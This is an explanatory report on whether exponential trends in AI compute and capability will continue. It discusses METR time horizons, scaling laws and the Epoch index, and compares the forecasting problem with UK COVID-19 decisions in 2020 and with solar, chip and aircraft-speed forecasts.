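# How policymakers judge whether exponential trends in AI capability will continue

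## What is growing, and why governments need a view on it

Since about 2010, companies and universities have used rapidly increasing amounts of computing power to build artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and the systems have become much more capable. Several measures of this progress and the spending behind it have grown by a roughly constant factor each year. Governments have to decide whether to plan for this growth to continue. A ministry that drafts a law or approves a power line in 2026 will see the result in 2028 or later, and what AI systems can do by then depends on whether the trends hold, slow or speed up.

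In the second International AI Safety Report, written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judged that AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly stall, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. They found little agreement among experts on which is most likely. Some of this disagreement is real, but some arises because people use "exponential" to mean different things.

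### Exponential growth and the S-curve

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same factor in each equal period, so its doubling time stays the same as it gets larger. The doubling time in months is 12 × log 2 / log(annual growth factor). A quantity that grows 5-fold a year doubles about every 5 months. One that doubles every 7 months grows 3.3-fold a year, and one that doubles every 4 months grows 8-fold.

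| Step | Adding 1 each step | Doubling each step | Height on a logarithmic scale (doublings so far) | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 6 | 60 |
| 8 | 9 | 256 | 8 | 204 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 10 | 506 |
| 12 | 13 | 4,096 | 12 | 804 |

On a logarithmic scale, multiplying by a given factor always covers the same distance, so the gap between 1 and 2 is as wide as the gap between 512 and 1,024. Exponential growth appears as a straight line, and a change in the growth rate is easy to spot because the line bends. The scale also makes very rapid growth look gradual.

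The last column follows a sigmoid, or S-curve, which grows almost exponentially at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. At the inflection point, growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down. In the logistic curve, the most common version, this happens at half the ceiling, which the column reaches at about step 10.

At step 6, the exponential is at 64 and the S-curve is at 60, and no AI measurement is precise enough to tell them apart. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) pointed to a widely shared estimate of 12 hours whose confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The early part of an S-curve also reveals very little about where the ceiling is, because small changes in the data move the fitted ceiling enormously. Anyone arguing that a trend is about to level off, or that it isn't, therefore needs evidence from outside the curve, such as whether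 something the growth depends on is running short.

### From money to capability

The growth depends on companies raising money, buying specialised chips, housing them in data centres and running them for weeks or months to train a model. Training means adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model predicts its training data well. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). The largest training runs have probably used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of a leading run at about $500 million and give projections of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation.

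AI capability depends on algorithms as well as compute. Better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less compute. For language models, the best estimate is that this efficiency improves by a factor of about 3 a year, though the data are compatible with anything from 2 to 6. If training compute grows by a factor of 5 a year, the combined yearly increase is about 15-fold, or between 10-fold and 30-fold given the uncertainty about algorithms alone. Developers have also begun to spend more compute after the initial training, on refining models and on letting them work longer on each answer, so training compute is a weaker guide to a model's capability than it was a few years ago.

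A scaling law links compute to capability. It is an observed relationship between a model's error and its size, data and training compute. "Error" here means roughly how badly the model predicts the next piece of a text it has not seen. In the usual form, each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the error that more training can still remove. With an illustrative exponent of 0.05, that fraction is about 11%, and removing 11% of what remains takes another tenfold increase. Steady improvement therefore needs exponentially growing compute, so it depends heavily on whether the spending can continue.

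According to Bengio and colleagues, the regularity has held across six orders of magnitude of model size. It is still an empirical pattern, not guaranteed to hold beyond the range people have observed. It also predicts only the average error over a great deal of text, most of which no customer pays for. A slightly lower error might mean that a model gets a legal argument right, or only that it guesses punctuation slightly better. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, ran into this problem with GPT-4.5, which it discontinued even though the model had improved about as much as scaling laws implied.

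### Inputs, measured capability and economic effects

People who say that AI is growing exponentially may mean its inputs (compute and spending), its test scores, or its economic effects. These are separate trends. GPT-4.5 is a small example of inputs growing faster than usefulness, and the reverse can also happen.

Among the inputs to AI, training compute for the most compute-intensive models was growing about fivefold a year as of February 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, found a similar rate over a longer period, with compute doubling every 5 to 6 months from 2010 to 2024. By comparison, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. Meta announced plans to spend $65 billion, and OpenAI $500 billion. In the most recent outside review, staff from METR, a Berkeley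 nonprofit that tests AI models, examined internal data at the AI company Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they saw no sign of a major slowdown in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but they were not very confident in that conclusion and had changed their minds about the obstacles several times during the work.

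The best-known measure of capability is also METR's. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues defined the 50% time horizon: the length of task, in the working time of a skilled human, that an AI system completes half the time. It measures how hard a task is, not how long the machine runs. The paper found a doubling about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. Lee gives a sense of the distance covered:

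- GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, managed tasks of about 30 seconds.
- GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023.
- GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025.
- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, which is the estimate with the very wide interval.

By May 2026, models had improved beyond what METR's existing tasks could reliably measure, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has since carried a warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. It presented new evaluations of public models and added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, put the time horizon of recent models such as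 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a human work week, doubling every 3.6 months. That number comes from one news outlet citing another, so it deserves some caution.

The same update also reported weaker performance on some tasks. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than humans did. The exponential trend therefore concerns tasks whose success a computer can check. Developers can train models on such tasks by automatically rewarding correct answers, which is much harder for tasks like choosing a research direction.

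The same progress is linear on a second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI maintains. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, soon stop distinguishing between the best models because their scores all approach 100%. The paper therefore gives each model a number for its capability, *C*, and each benchmark a number for its difficulty, *D*, and assumes that a model's score follows a sigmoid in *C* − *D*, with a score of 50% where the two are equal. It fits this curve to results from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, and finds that the capability of the leading models rose by a steady 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), a little more than half the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

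So is capability growing exponentially or not? It depends on the measure. Ho and colleagues also found that their number predicts the time horizon fairly well, through the formula

time horizon = exp(3.69 × *C* − 4.58).

Adding 0.55 to *C* multiplies the horizon by about 7.6. For the same models over the same years, *C* therefore rises in a straight line while the horizon grows exponentially. Scores on any single benchmark tend to follow an S-curve, which flattens because few questions remain that the models get wrong.

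Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure can show how fast AI capability is growing, because none has units that always stand for the same amount of "better", as degrees Celsius do for heat. This seems right, but even careful people overlook it. O'Neill and colleagues took the seven-month doubling to mean that AI systems become over three times more capable each year, but it was the length of the tasks that tripled. We can't tell from the data whether a system that handles three-hour tasks is three times as capable as one that handles one-hour tasks. Officials can still use the time horizon for questions about task length.

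It is easier to establish that a trend has changed pace than to establish the shape of its curve, since a change of pace only requires comparing a measure with its own past. METR's investigation of Anthropic found that the company's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Infobae adds that METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause. If so, capability growth sped up without a matching change in its main input. The public cannot check METR's conclusions because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, as Mother Jones reported in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think that spending and other inputs explain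 much of the acceleration.

Economic effects are the hardest of the three to measure. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues counted at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems, which have spread faster than the personal computer did, but usage figures don't measure benefit. Some studies found that programmers finished certain tasks 20–30% faster with AI, while another found that experienced programmers on complex tasks worked 19% slower and believed they had sped up. Medical systems that match doctors in research settings often need another three to five years to reach wide use, because regulators must approve them and hospitals must adapt to using them. Economic effects could therefore keep growing for years as existing systems spread, even if every AI laboratory stopped training new models.

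Figures from inside AI companies show that test scores can greatly overstate how well AI does ordinary work, even where adoption isn't slow. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI estimates that its agents (models that carry out multi-step work with software tools) completed 46% of such tasks without human help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. But in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam calculated in November 2026 that at 80% reliability the agents manage tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows it may be up to ten times faster, but that would still leave a factor of three or four.

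### Which decisions depend on the answer

Different parts of government need to follow different trends. Grid planners, for example, care about inputs such as electricity. Bengio and colleagues cite projections that the largest training runs in 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts of power, and experts in one forecasting survey expected AI to take 7.4% of US electricity by the end of that year. Chip plants take three to five years to build. A government that waits for proof of demand will be years late if the demand is real, but building early risks leaving it with power stations that nobody needs.

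Security agencies should track what AI models can do, because a model that can break into a hospital's network is dangerous as soon as one hostile group has it, even if few others use it. Labour ministries and treasuries can rely more on what they observe in the economy. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that safety and security measures should follow capability, while workforce policy can respond to job losses and productivity changes as they appear.

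Legislation is the most difficult case because it takes a long time to pass and longer to amend. Suppose a law needs 24 months from first draft to entry into force, and the best AI system has a time horizon of one hour when drafting begins. From that same starting point, the horizon when the law takes effect could be very different depending on the pace of progress. If it doubles every 7 months, it will double about 3.4 times and reach about 11 hours. If it doubles every 4 months, it will double 6 times and reach 64 hours. If progress stops on the first day, it will still be one hour.

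The delay does more damage than uncertainty about the doubling time alone. After 12 months, the two growth rates give 3.3 hours and 8 hours, a ratio of 2.4. After 24 months, the ratio is 6, and after 36 months it is over 14. A government that cannot improve its forecast can still reduce the harm from a wrong one by shortening the time between a decision and its effect or by setting a review date.

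The review may have to come soon. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments decide in advance which observations would make them rethink their plans, such as an AI system completing several-week software projects on its own. If leading models can in fact handle tasks of about one work week, one more doubling would bring them to two, at least on METR's kind of task and at METR's 50% success rate. At the rates above, that would take four to seven months.

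## COVID-19 in early 2020, and what the comparison with AI shows

In early 2020 British ministers had to judge whether a much faster exponential trend would continue. COVID-19 infections were doubling every few days, and any measure against them took weeks to show results. People who expect AI progress to continue often point to this episode, because the official figures were still small when the most important decisions had to be made. The episode is also unusually well documented. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), 166 witnesses gave oral evidence on how the UK's four governments made their decisions.

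### From the first meeting to the lockdown

Ministers got most of their scientific advice from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), a panel that the government assembles for each crisis. SAGE first met about the virus on 22 January 2020, according to the report by the Inquiry's chair, Baroness Hallett (2025, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*). Patrick Vallance, the government's Chief Scientific Adviser, and Chris Whitty, the Chief Medical Officer for England, chaired SAGE together. SPI-M-O, a sub-group of epidemic modellers, did most of the work on how fast the virus was spreading.

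Hallett called February "a lost month". Social Care Today's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) reported that the Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, chaired no meetings of the government's emergency committee that month, and that activity slowed over the school half-term break. John Edmunds, one of the modellers advising the government, told the Inquiry that the group had also been slow to work out what a lockdown would do, because he was not sure that politicians would accept such a radical measure. Ministers therefore had no detailed modelling of a lockdown. Hallett concluded that by the time anyone in government considered one, it was too late to avoid it.

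Large events went ahead in the first half of March, including a rugby international at Twickenham on the 7th and the Cheltenham horse racing festival from the 10th to the 13th, according to BBC News' *February warning Covid could swamp NHS, inquiry told*. Around then, the official count was 590 cases and 10 deaths, though the true numbers were higher. Whitty told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that people had been unable to conceive how such small numbers would become very large in an extremely short time.

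On 16 March the government introduced its first broad restrictions, but only as advice: self-isolation, household quarantine and social distancing. The same day, a team led by Neil Ferguson at Imperial College London published a report that in effect used a doubling time of more than five days. HuffPost's *The UK Was Never Four Weeks Behind Italy* argues that this figure was much too long and that it dominated discussion among the modellers.

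Two days later Whitty sent Johnson a paper called "Protecting London", which later came before the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). London had 800 intensive-care beds, and COVID-19 patients already occupied more than 100 of them. If the number of these patients kept doubling every five to six days and the new restrictions had no effect, the beds would be full in 15 days.

By 20 March the estimate had changed, and SPI-M-O's *Consensus view on Covid-19* (2020) put the doubling time of intensive-care cases at three to five days. The modellers thought it very likely that London would exceed its intensive-care capacity by the end of the month, even if the government took further measures that day. They estimated that the rest of the country was one to two weeks behind. On 23 March Johnson announced a national lockdown and ordered people to stay at home.

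Accounts still differ on exactly when the advisers realised that the epidemic was moving faster than they had thought. Vallance told MPs that SAGE's advice changed because the doubling time turned out to be three days, not six or seven, and that the epidemic was further ahead than the modelling groups had believed. The blog julesandjames (2023) objected in a letter to the Inquiry that Vallance's account of mid-March did not match the documents of the time. Its author dates the correction to SAGE's minutes of 23 March. Whitty's paper at least partly supports the blog, since it still used a doubling time of five to six days on 18 March.

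### Three days or five

A two-day disagreement about doubling time substantially changes a two-week forecast. Over 14 days, a quantity that doubles every five days grows about 7-fold (2 to the power 14/5), and one that doubles every three days grows about 25-fold (2 to the power 14/3). The table applies these growth rates to London's intensive-care beds, starting from 100 patients.

| Doubling time | Growth over 14 days | Patients after 14 days | Days until 800 beds are full |
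|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 25-fold | 2,540 | 9 |
| 5 days | 7-fold | 700 | 15 |
| 6 days | 5-fold | 500 | 18 |
| 7 days | 4-fold | 400 | 21 |

The 14-day period was chosen because SPI-M-O expected any new measure to take two to three weeks to affect intensive-care admissions, and school closures to take a week or two longer. If ministers had ordered a lockdown on 18 March, a doubling time of five days would have given London about 700 patients when the lockdown began to work, and it would have had enough beds for them. With a doubling time of three days, London would have had over 2,500, more than three times its number of beds.

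The same calculation works for other trends. The time left to decide is the number of doublings between today's level and the level that does serious harm, multiplied by the doubling time, minus the time a response needs to take effect. For example, if there are 100 patients now and 800 would do serious harm, three doublings remain. If each doubling takes five days, harm is 15 days away, and a measure that takes 14 days to work leaves one day to decide. If each takes three days, harm is nine days away and the decision is already five days late. If the measure needs three weeks, the decision is late on either estimate.

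An error in the starting figure matters less than an error in the doubling time. If London had actually had 200 patients on 18 March, the beds would have filled three to six days (one doubling) earlier, and the forecast would have been half the true number on every later date. An error in the doubling time grows with every later date. After two weeks, a forecast with a three-day doubling time is 3.6 times as high as one with a five-day doubling time, and after three weeks it is 7 times as high.

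None of this needs a sophisticated model. Dominic Cummings, then an adviser to Johnson, told the Inquiry that models had not played a big part in moving the government towards lockdown. Written evidence from his data specialist, Ben Warner, supports this, according to Simmons in *The Covid Inquiry is exposing lockdown's dodgy models*. But the decision did need the right growth rate, and the advisory system did badly at providing it.

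Part of the trouble may have been how SAGE reached a single answer. Its minutes recorded a consensus and left out minority opinions. Leon Danon, a modeller at the University of Bristol, told the Inquiry that groups from two London institutions dominated SPI-M-O and that its advice was less robust as a result. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist in Edinburgh, thought that SAGE put too much emphasis on consensus. Hallett disagreed on balance, finding that a unified view spared ministers from choosing between experts. She accepted an estimate that reaching it took two days at most.

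Infections that double every three days grow about 1.6-fold in two days, so even two days matters. But giving ministers one central figure probably did more harm. A minister who hears that the doubling time is "five to six days" has no reason to ask what would happen if it were three. Whitty told the Inquiry that SAGE should have stated its level of confidence from the beginning, and Hallett recommends that future minutes include this, along with what the uncertainty depends on.

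### Exponential growth bias

Whitty's remark about the 590 cases describes what psychologists call exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate exponential growth by projecting it as closer to a straight line than it is. For example, if an official knew that the count had risen from 295 to 590 in the past five days and added another 295 for every five days, he would expect 2,360 cases after 30 days. If he doubled the count every five days instead, he would expect almost 38,000. With a doubling time of three days, the straight line would give about 3,500 cases after 30 days and the exponential about 600,000.

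Hallett's report contains evidence that people at the top of government found this hard. Vallance wrote in his evening notes on 22 July 2020 that Johnson had "struggled with the whole concept of doubling times". Helen MacNamara, then Deputy Cabinet Secretary, said that many ministers lacked confidence in their ability to follow technical material. Hallett recommends preparing a short course in scientific and modelling concepts that ministers and officials could take at the start of an emergency.

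The note about Johnson is weak evidence of what he understood in March, because it dates from four months after the lockdown. More importantly, the modellers understood exponential growth and still relied on a doubling time that was too long. Training would have helped ministers see what "doubling every five days" meant, but it would not have shown them that the correct doubling time was three days.

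### What a week's delay cost

Hallett concluded that the government should have imposed the lockdown a week earlier, on or immediately after 16 March. According to figures the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published with her report, this would have reduced deaths in England in the first wave, up to 1 July 2020, by about 23,000, or 48%. The figures come from modelling by Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College.

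In February 2026 Ed Humpherson, who heads the UK's statistics regulator, wrote to the Inquiry to criticise how it had presented the number. His letter was published by the Office for Statistics Regulation as *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*. First, the Inquiry's summary claimed that modelling had "established" what would have happened, which overstated how certain any model can be. Second, the summary misdescribed the comparison, because Ferguson had confirmed to the regulator that his model moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March forward by a week. The estimate of 23,000 deaths therefore covers the combined effect of these changes, and it doesn't show how many deaths an earlier lockdown alone would have prevented.

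Ben Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, accepted the first point in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, agreeing that "established" was too definitive and noting that the full report had used more careful wording. He argued that the second point changed nothing, because Hallett had based her conclusion on all the evidence and not on one model. That is a fair defence of the conclusion but a poor defence of the number, which most people will remember as the effect of the lockdown.

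Other critics went further. Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson argued that the Inquiry had presented speculative modelling as settled fact (Johnston, 2026, *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*). An opinion article in UnHerd (2025) accused Hallett of ignoring published research on lockdowns and mortality, and cited a meta-analysis in which lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by little more than 3%. That figure is an average across many places and many kinds of rule, so it is weak evidence about how many lives England would have saved by locking down a week earlier, but it shows how widely the estimates differ.

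A rough calculation suggests that 48% is not unreasonably high. If infections were doubling every five days, introducing every measure a week earlier would have stopped the growth at a level 62% lower. With a doubling time of three days, the level would have been 80% lower. Like the Imperial model, this calculation assumes that the measures are what stopped the growth.

The timing of the peak gives some reason to doubt that the lockdown alone caused it. Wood, Wit and colleagues (2025) point out that deaths, intensive-care occupancy and ventilator use had all peaked by 10 April, earlier than policymakers had expected. A lockdown announced on 23 March should have begun to reduce intensive-care admissions between 6 and 13 April, according to SPI-M-O's estimate of the delay. Occupancy normally peaks some time after admissions do, because patients stay for days or weeks. So admissions had probably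 begun to fall before the lockdown could have had its full effect, and the advice of 16 March and people's own caution probably helped. This fits another of Hallett's findings, that earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or even unnecessary.

Hallett and several of her critics could agree that, whatever stopped the growth, it would have stopped at a much lower level if it had ended a week sooner. For deciding how to treat an exponential trend, that point matters more than the exact number of deaths.

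### When a projection prompts people to act

In his paper of 18 March, Whitty projected that the beds would fill in 15 days if the existing restrictions had no effect. Such a projection is meant to persuade people to act so that the condition does not hold. If they do, the projected outcome does not happen, and anyone who has forgotten the condition will think that the forecaster was wrong.

By the autumn of 2020, British modellers had drafted several "reasonable worst-case scenarios", which describe the worst that could realistically happen if nobody took countermeasures. At the end of October, the government publicly used these scenarios to justify a second lockdown. When reality turned out milder, newspapers and some politicians attacked the modellers for failed predictions. Ferguson told the Inquiry that critics had portrayed the modellers as "relentlessly over-pessimistic doom-mongers".

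Hallett traces the confusion to ministers' failure to understand the difference between forecasts and scenarios. A forecast is an estimate of what will happen, such as the number of cases next week, while a scenario is an estimate of what would happen under certain conditions, such as how many patients would need intensive care if the government introduced new rules next month. Whitty said that the advisers never presented the scenarios as predictions, but people often took them that way. The government made this more likely by using worst-case scenarios to defend a decision.

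If every failed projection can be excused by saying that people acted on it, no projection can ever be shown to be wrong. A fair test covers only the period before the action could have had any effect. New measures took at least two weeks to influence intensive care, so a projection made on 18 March could be tested fairly for about the next two weeks, whatever the government did in the meantime. Whitty's figures proved too optimistic within two days. By 20 March the modellers had shortened the doubling time and moved the date on which London would run out of beds from about 2 April to the end of March or earlier.

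The trend underestimated growth over the next week, but once corrected to a three-day doubling, it would have greatly overestimated growth over the next month. Continuing that doubling from 100 patients on 18 March gives about 20,000 people in intensive care in London alone by 10 April, when occupancy had already peaked.

*Conflating Convenience with Correctness*, a sceptical essay on the many exponential charts published during the pandemic, blames errors of the second kind on two assumptions: that the form of the equation is known and fixed, and that its parameters are fixed too. The essay compares early COVID-19 data to the count of website visitors in the internet bubble of 1999, which also fit an exponential curve for a while. This scepticism would have been disastrous advice for a health minister in mid-March, because the growth only had to last another nine days to fill London's hospital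 beds. But the criticism is right about anyone who extends the curve for months without asking what might slow the growth.

### Applying the comparison to AI

The AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser, in September 2025, and the philosopher Will MacAskill are among those who have compared attitudes to AI with attitudes to the virus in early 2020. They argue that in February 2020 the number of patients was still too small to seem worrying, but it was growing alarmingly fast. In the same way, someone who now dismisses AI because it still makes silly mistakes, or because it has had little effect on the economy so far, is judging it by its current state and overlooking how fast it is improving.

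A common reply is that COVID-19 is a strange example because it did not keep growing exponentially. In a discussion of AI at Latent Space, one reader answered that the numbers levelled off because people took the warnings seriously. That is partly true of the first wave in Britain, as the dates above suggest, but it doesn't make the comparison evidence that AI progress will continue. If growth stopped because people reacted to it, then human decisions can end a trend, and a government forecasting AI progress must also consider what companies, investors and other governments will decide.

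The comparison is weakened by the fact that epidemics and AI capabilities grow for different reasons. Each infected person infects others, so the number of new infections is proportional to the number of people already infected, and this produces exponential growth without anybody planning or paying for it. Companies have to pay for each new generation of AI systems, and each costs several times more than the last. The nearest equivalent to contagion is the use of AI in AI research, to which METR attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. If that effect becomes strong enough, AI progress will look more like an epidemic than it does now, but there is little published evidence for the effect.

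An epidemic also has a limit that anyone can calculate. Epidemiologists write *R* for the number of people whom one infected person infects at the start, when nobody is immune. Once only a fraction 1/*R* of the population can still catch the disease, each case leads to just one more, and the number of new infections stops rising. With an *R* of 3, this happens when two-thirds of people are immune. Population size alone also limits the number of doublings. Going from one infection to the whole population of the UK takes 26 doublings, which is 78 days at three days each and 130 days at five. People could therefore know in February 2020 that the growth would end within months, but that it could do terrible damage first.

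No such calculation exists for AI. The time horizon has doubled more than ten times since GPT-3.5, and nobody can say whether 2 more doublings are possible or 20. There might be a limit to how long or difficult a task can usefully be, but nobody has derived one comparable to the two-thirds immunity threshold for COVID-19. Neither sceptics nor optimists can therefore show how close the trend is to a ceiling.

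Intensive care patient numbers were tied more directly to harm than the AI time horizon is. London had 800 intensive care beds, so a shortage would begin once more than 800 patients needed one. Two more doublings of the time horizon would take the best AI systems from about a week of work to about a month, but no known harm begins as reliably at a month.

Although a pandemic grows much faster than AI capability, the delays in responding to them are about the same when measured in doublings. A COVID-19 measure took 14 to 21 days to work, during which infections could double about 3 to 7 times. Over the 24 months that the law in the earlier example takes, the time horizon could double 3.4 to 6 times. AI officials have more days to think, but they are no better placed than Johnson was if they wait for the harm to become obvious before they begin.

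Policymakers are worse placed to discover errors about AI than they were with COVID-19. In March 2020 SAGE expected to know within two or three weeks what the first restrictions had achieved, and modellers corrected their estimate of the doubling time within days, using better data. An error about AI can last much longer, because the measurements are less precise and arrive every few months. The British experience also gives little reassurance about the quality of expert estimates. The modellers understood the mechanism well and could count patients, but their estimate of the doubling time, the number that mattered most, was still wrong by almost a factor of two.

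The pandemic doesn't show whether AI will keep improving at its recent pace, but it does show that small effects so far are a bad reason for a government to do nothing. The 590 cases reported by 12 March 2020 gave almost no indication of how many there would be a month later. The growth rate was much more informative, but only when combined with a reason to expect the growth to last that long. In early 2020, that reason was that nearly everyone could still catch the virus. Expecting AI progress to continue requires a different reason, such as how similar technology trends have behaved over decades.

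## Solar power, computer chips and aircraft speed: how earlier technology trends were forecast

For more than a decade, the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that the growth of solar power would level off almost immediately, but it kept increasing. Governments set up the IEA in response to the 1973 oil crisis, and ministries and investors use its annual *World Energy Outlook* for planning.

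### Solar power and the IEA

The 2010 edition forecast 294 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity worldwide in 2030, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Solar Power*. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, though solar panels only reach their full output in strong sun. The world passed that forecast about 14 years early, with about 305 GW in 2016, according to Business Insider's *One chart shows how solar energy growth is skyrocketing compared to predictions*.

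Later editions started from a higher level, but their projections flattened just as quickly. The 2015 edition projected average additions of 34.4 GW a year, according to Energi og Klima's *Why IEA still misses out on the solar expansion*. The world actually added 76 GW in 2016 and 97 GW in 2017. In the central scenario of the 2018 edition, yearly additions fell to about 90 GW by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The world added 593 GW in 2024, according to Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland, writing in pv magazine. That is twice the total capacity that the 2010 edition projected for 2030.

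Small errors in the assumed growth rate caused much of the shortfall in solar forecasts. Creutzig (2017), in *Why solar keeps being underestimated*, compared the IEA's projected growth of 16–32% a year between 1998 and 2010 with an actual average of 38%. Over ten years, growth of 19% a year multiplies capacity by 5.7, and growth of 38% multiplies it by 25. Even Greenpeace, which had no bias against solar, published scenarios that were too low. Creutzig's main explanation is that most energy models made too little allowance for falling prices. Panels became about 23% cheaper each time installed capacity doubled. Modellers also underestimated the effect of subsidies such as Germany's and ignored households willing to pay extra for green electricity.

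The IEA defends its projections by saying that they are not forecasts. Its *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* (2025) presents several scenarios, "none of which is a forecast". According to pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics*, Fatih Birol, the agency's executive director, gave a more specific defence in 2015, saying that the projections reflect the support governments offer on the day the IEA makes them.

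This distinction between forecasts and scenarios also caused a lot of trouble in the pandemic. It is a reasonable defence here, because governments later added a great deal of support. In 2008 China set a solar target of 1.8 GW for 2020, and by the end of 2016 it had raised that target to 105 GW.

But the scenarios look wrong even given their own assumptions. The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey points out in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* that the central scenario assumed governments would renew existing policies as they expired, yet still had yearly installations staying flat. If the world had about 400 GW at the end of 2017 and added 100 GW a year for 20 years, capacity would grow sixfold, or 2.6 doublings. Koomey puts the fall in cost at 20–25% per doubling, so panels would end up at about half their starting price. A fall that large would probably lead people to buy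 more panels each year.

The IEA also publishes outlooks for renewable energy that it does call forecasts, and these were too low as well. Between 2020 and 2022 it raised its forecast of renewable growth by 76%, according to Carbon Brief's *IEA's renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after 'largest ever' revision*. The agency attributed the last revision to the energy crisis and the policies that followed, which nobody could have fully foreseen in 2020. But support for solar had been increasing for years, and anyone who used the scenarios for planning was in effect assuming that the increase would stop.

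In *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?*, the IEA extended solar's growth as a straight line on a logarithmic scale to argue against relying on that method. Annual capacity additions had grown 27% a year for five years. At that rate they would pass 200 GW in 2020 and 2,100 GW in 2030, while the combined policy goals of the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and India required only about 70 GW a year. Extending the 27% growth from 97 GW in 2017 gives 517 GW in 2024, 13% below the actual figure.

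The same line gives almost 24,000 GW of additions in 2040. Lopez and his colleagues, who are much more optimistic about solar than the IEA, cite a total of 63,400 GW for a world that runs almost entirely on renewable power, and three years at that pace would exceed it. So additions must fall below the line at some point. The IEA already had an example in onshore wind, where yearly installations fell from 65 GW in 2015 to 44 GW in 2017 even though turbines kept getting cheaper.

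### Two trends that did break

Until about 2004, each new generation of computer processors ran at a higher clock speed, the number of basic steps a processor carries out per second. Intel's Pentium chip ran at 66 million steps a second in 1993, and the Pentium 4 reached 3.8 billion in 2004, a doubling about every two years. At that rate, clock speeds would have reached about 120 billion steps a second by 2014, but desktop processors that year ran at around 4 billion.

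The cause was heat. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM had described in 1974 how smaller transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip, could run faster without making it hotter. A transistor's power use is proportional to

capacitance × voltage² × clock speed.

In Dennard scaling, engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by 30%, which cuts its capacitance by 30%, and they can then lower the voltage by 30% and raise the clock speed by 40%. Power per transistor falls by about half (0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4). Each transistor also takes up half the area, so the heat per square millimetre stays the same. This depends on lowering the voltage at every step. By the mid-2000s engineers could hardly lower it any further, because at very low voltages transistors leak current even when switched off. If the voltage stays constant, the same step leaves power per transistor unchanged but halves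 the area, so the heat per square millimetre doubles.

Meanwhile the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling every two years, a trend known as Moore's law after Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore. The review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a test in which Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to processors from 1970 to 2014 and forecast the next four years. All the actual counts fell within the predicted range. Chipmakers used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip, which helps with any job that programmers can split into parts. In 2004 both trends looked equally solid, so a forecaster who extended them could have been right about transistors and badly wrong about clock speeds.

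In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander (2026) describes the rise in the aircraft speed record as the work of three or four successive technologies, starting with propellers and turbojets. Each one improved until it reached its limits, and then engineers replaced it with a better one. The last generation reached about 3,500 km/h in 1976, when the American SR-71 spy plane set a record that no jet aircraft has officially beaten. Alexander's explanation is that this kind of engine could not go much faster and no government wanted to pay for the next kind.

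People who expect AI progress to continue often argue that when one source of improvement runs out, another replaces it, so that many small S-curves add up to one long exponential. Aircraft speed grew this way for decades. But the argument includes no reason to expect the next technology to arrive on time, or at all.

### Choosing a reference class

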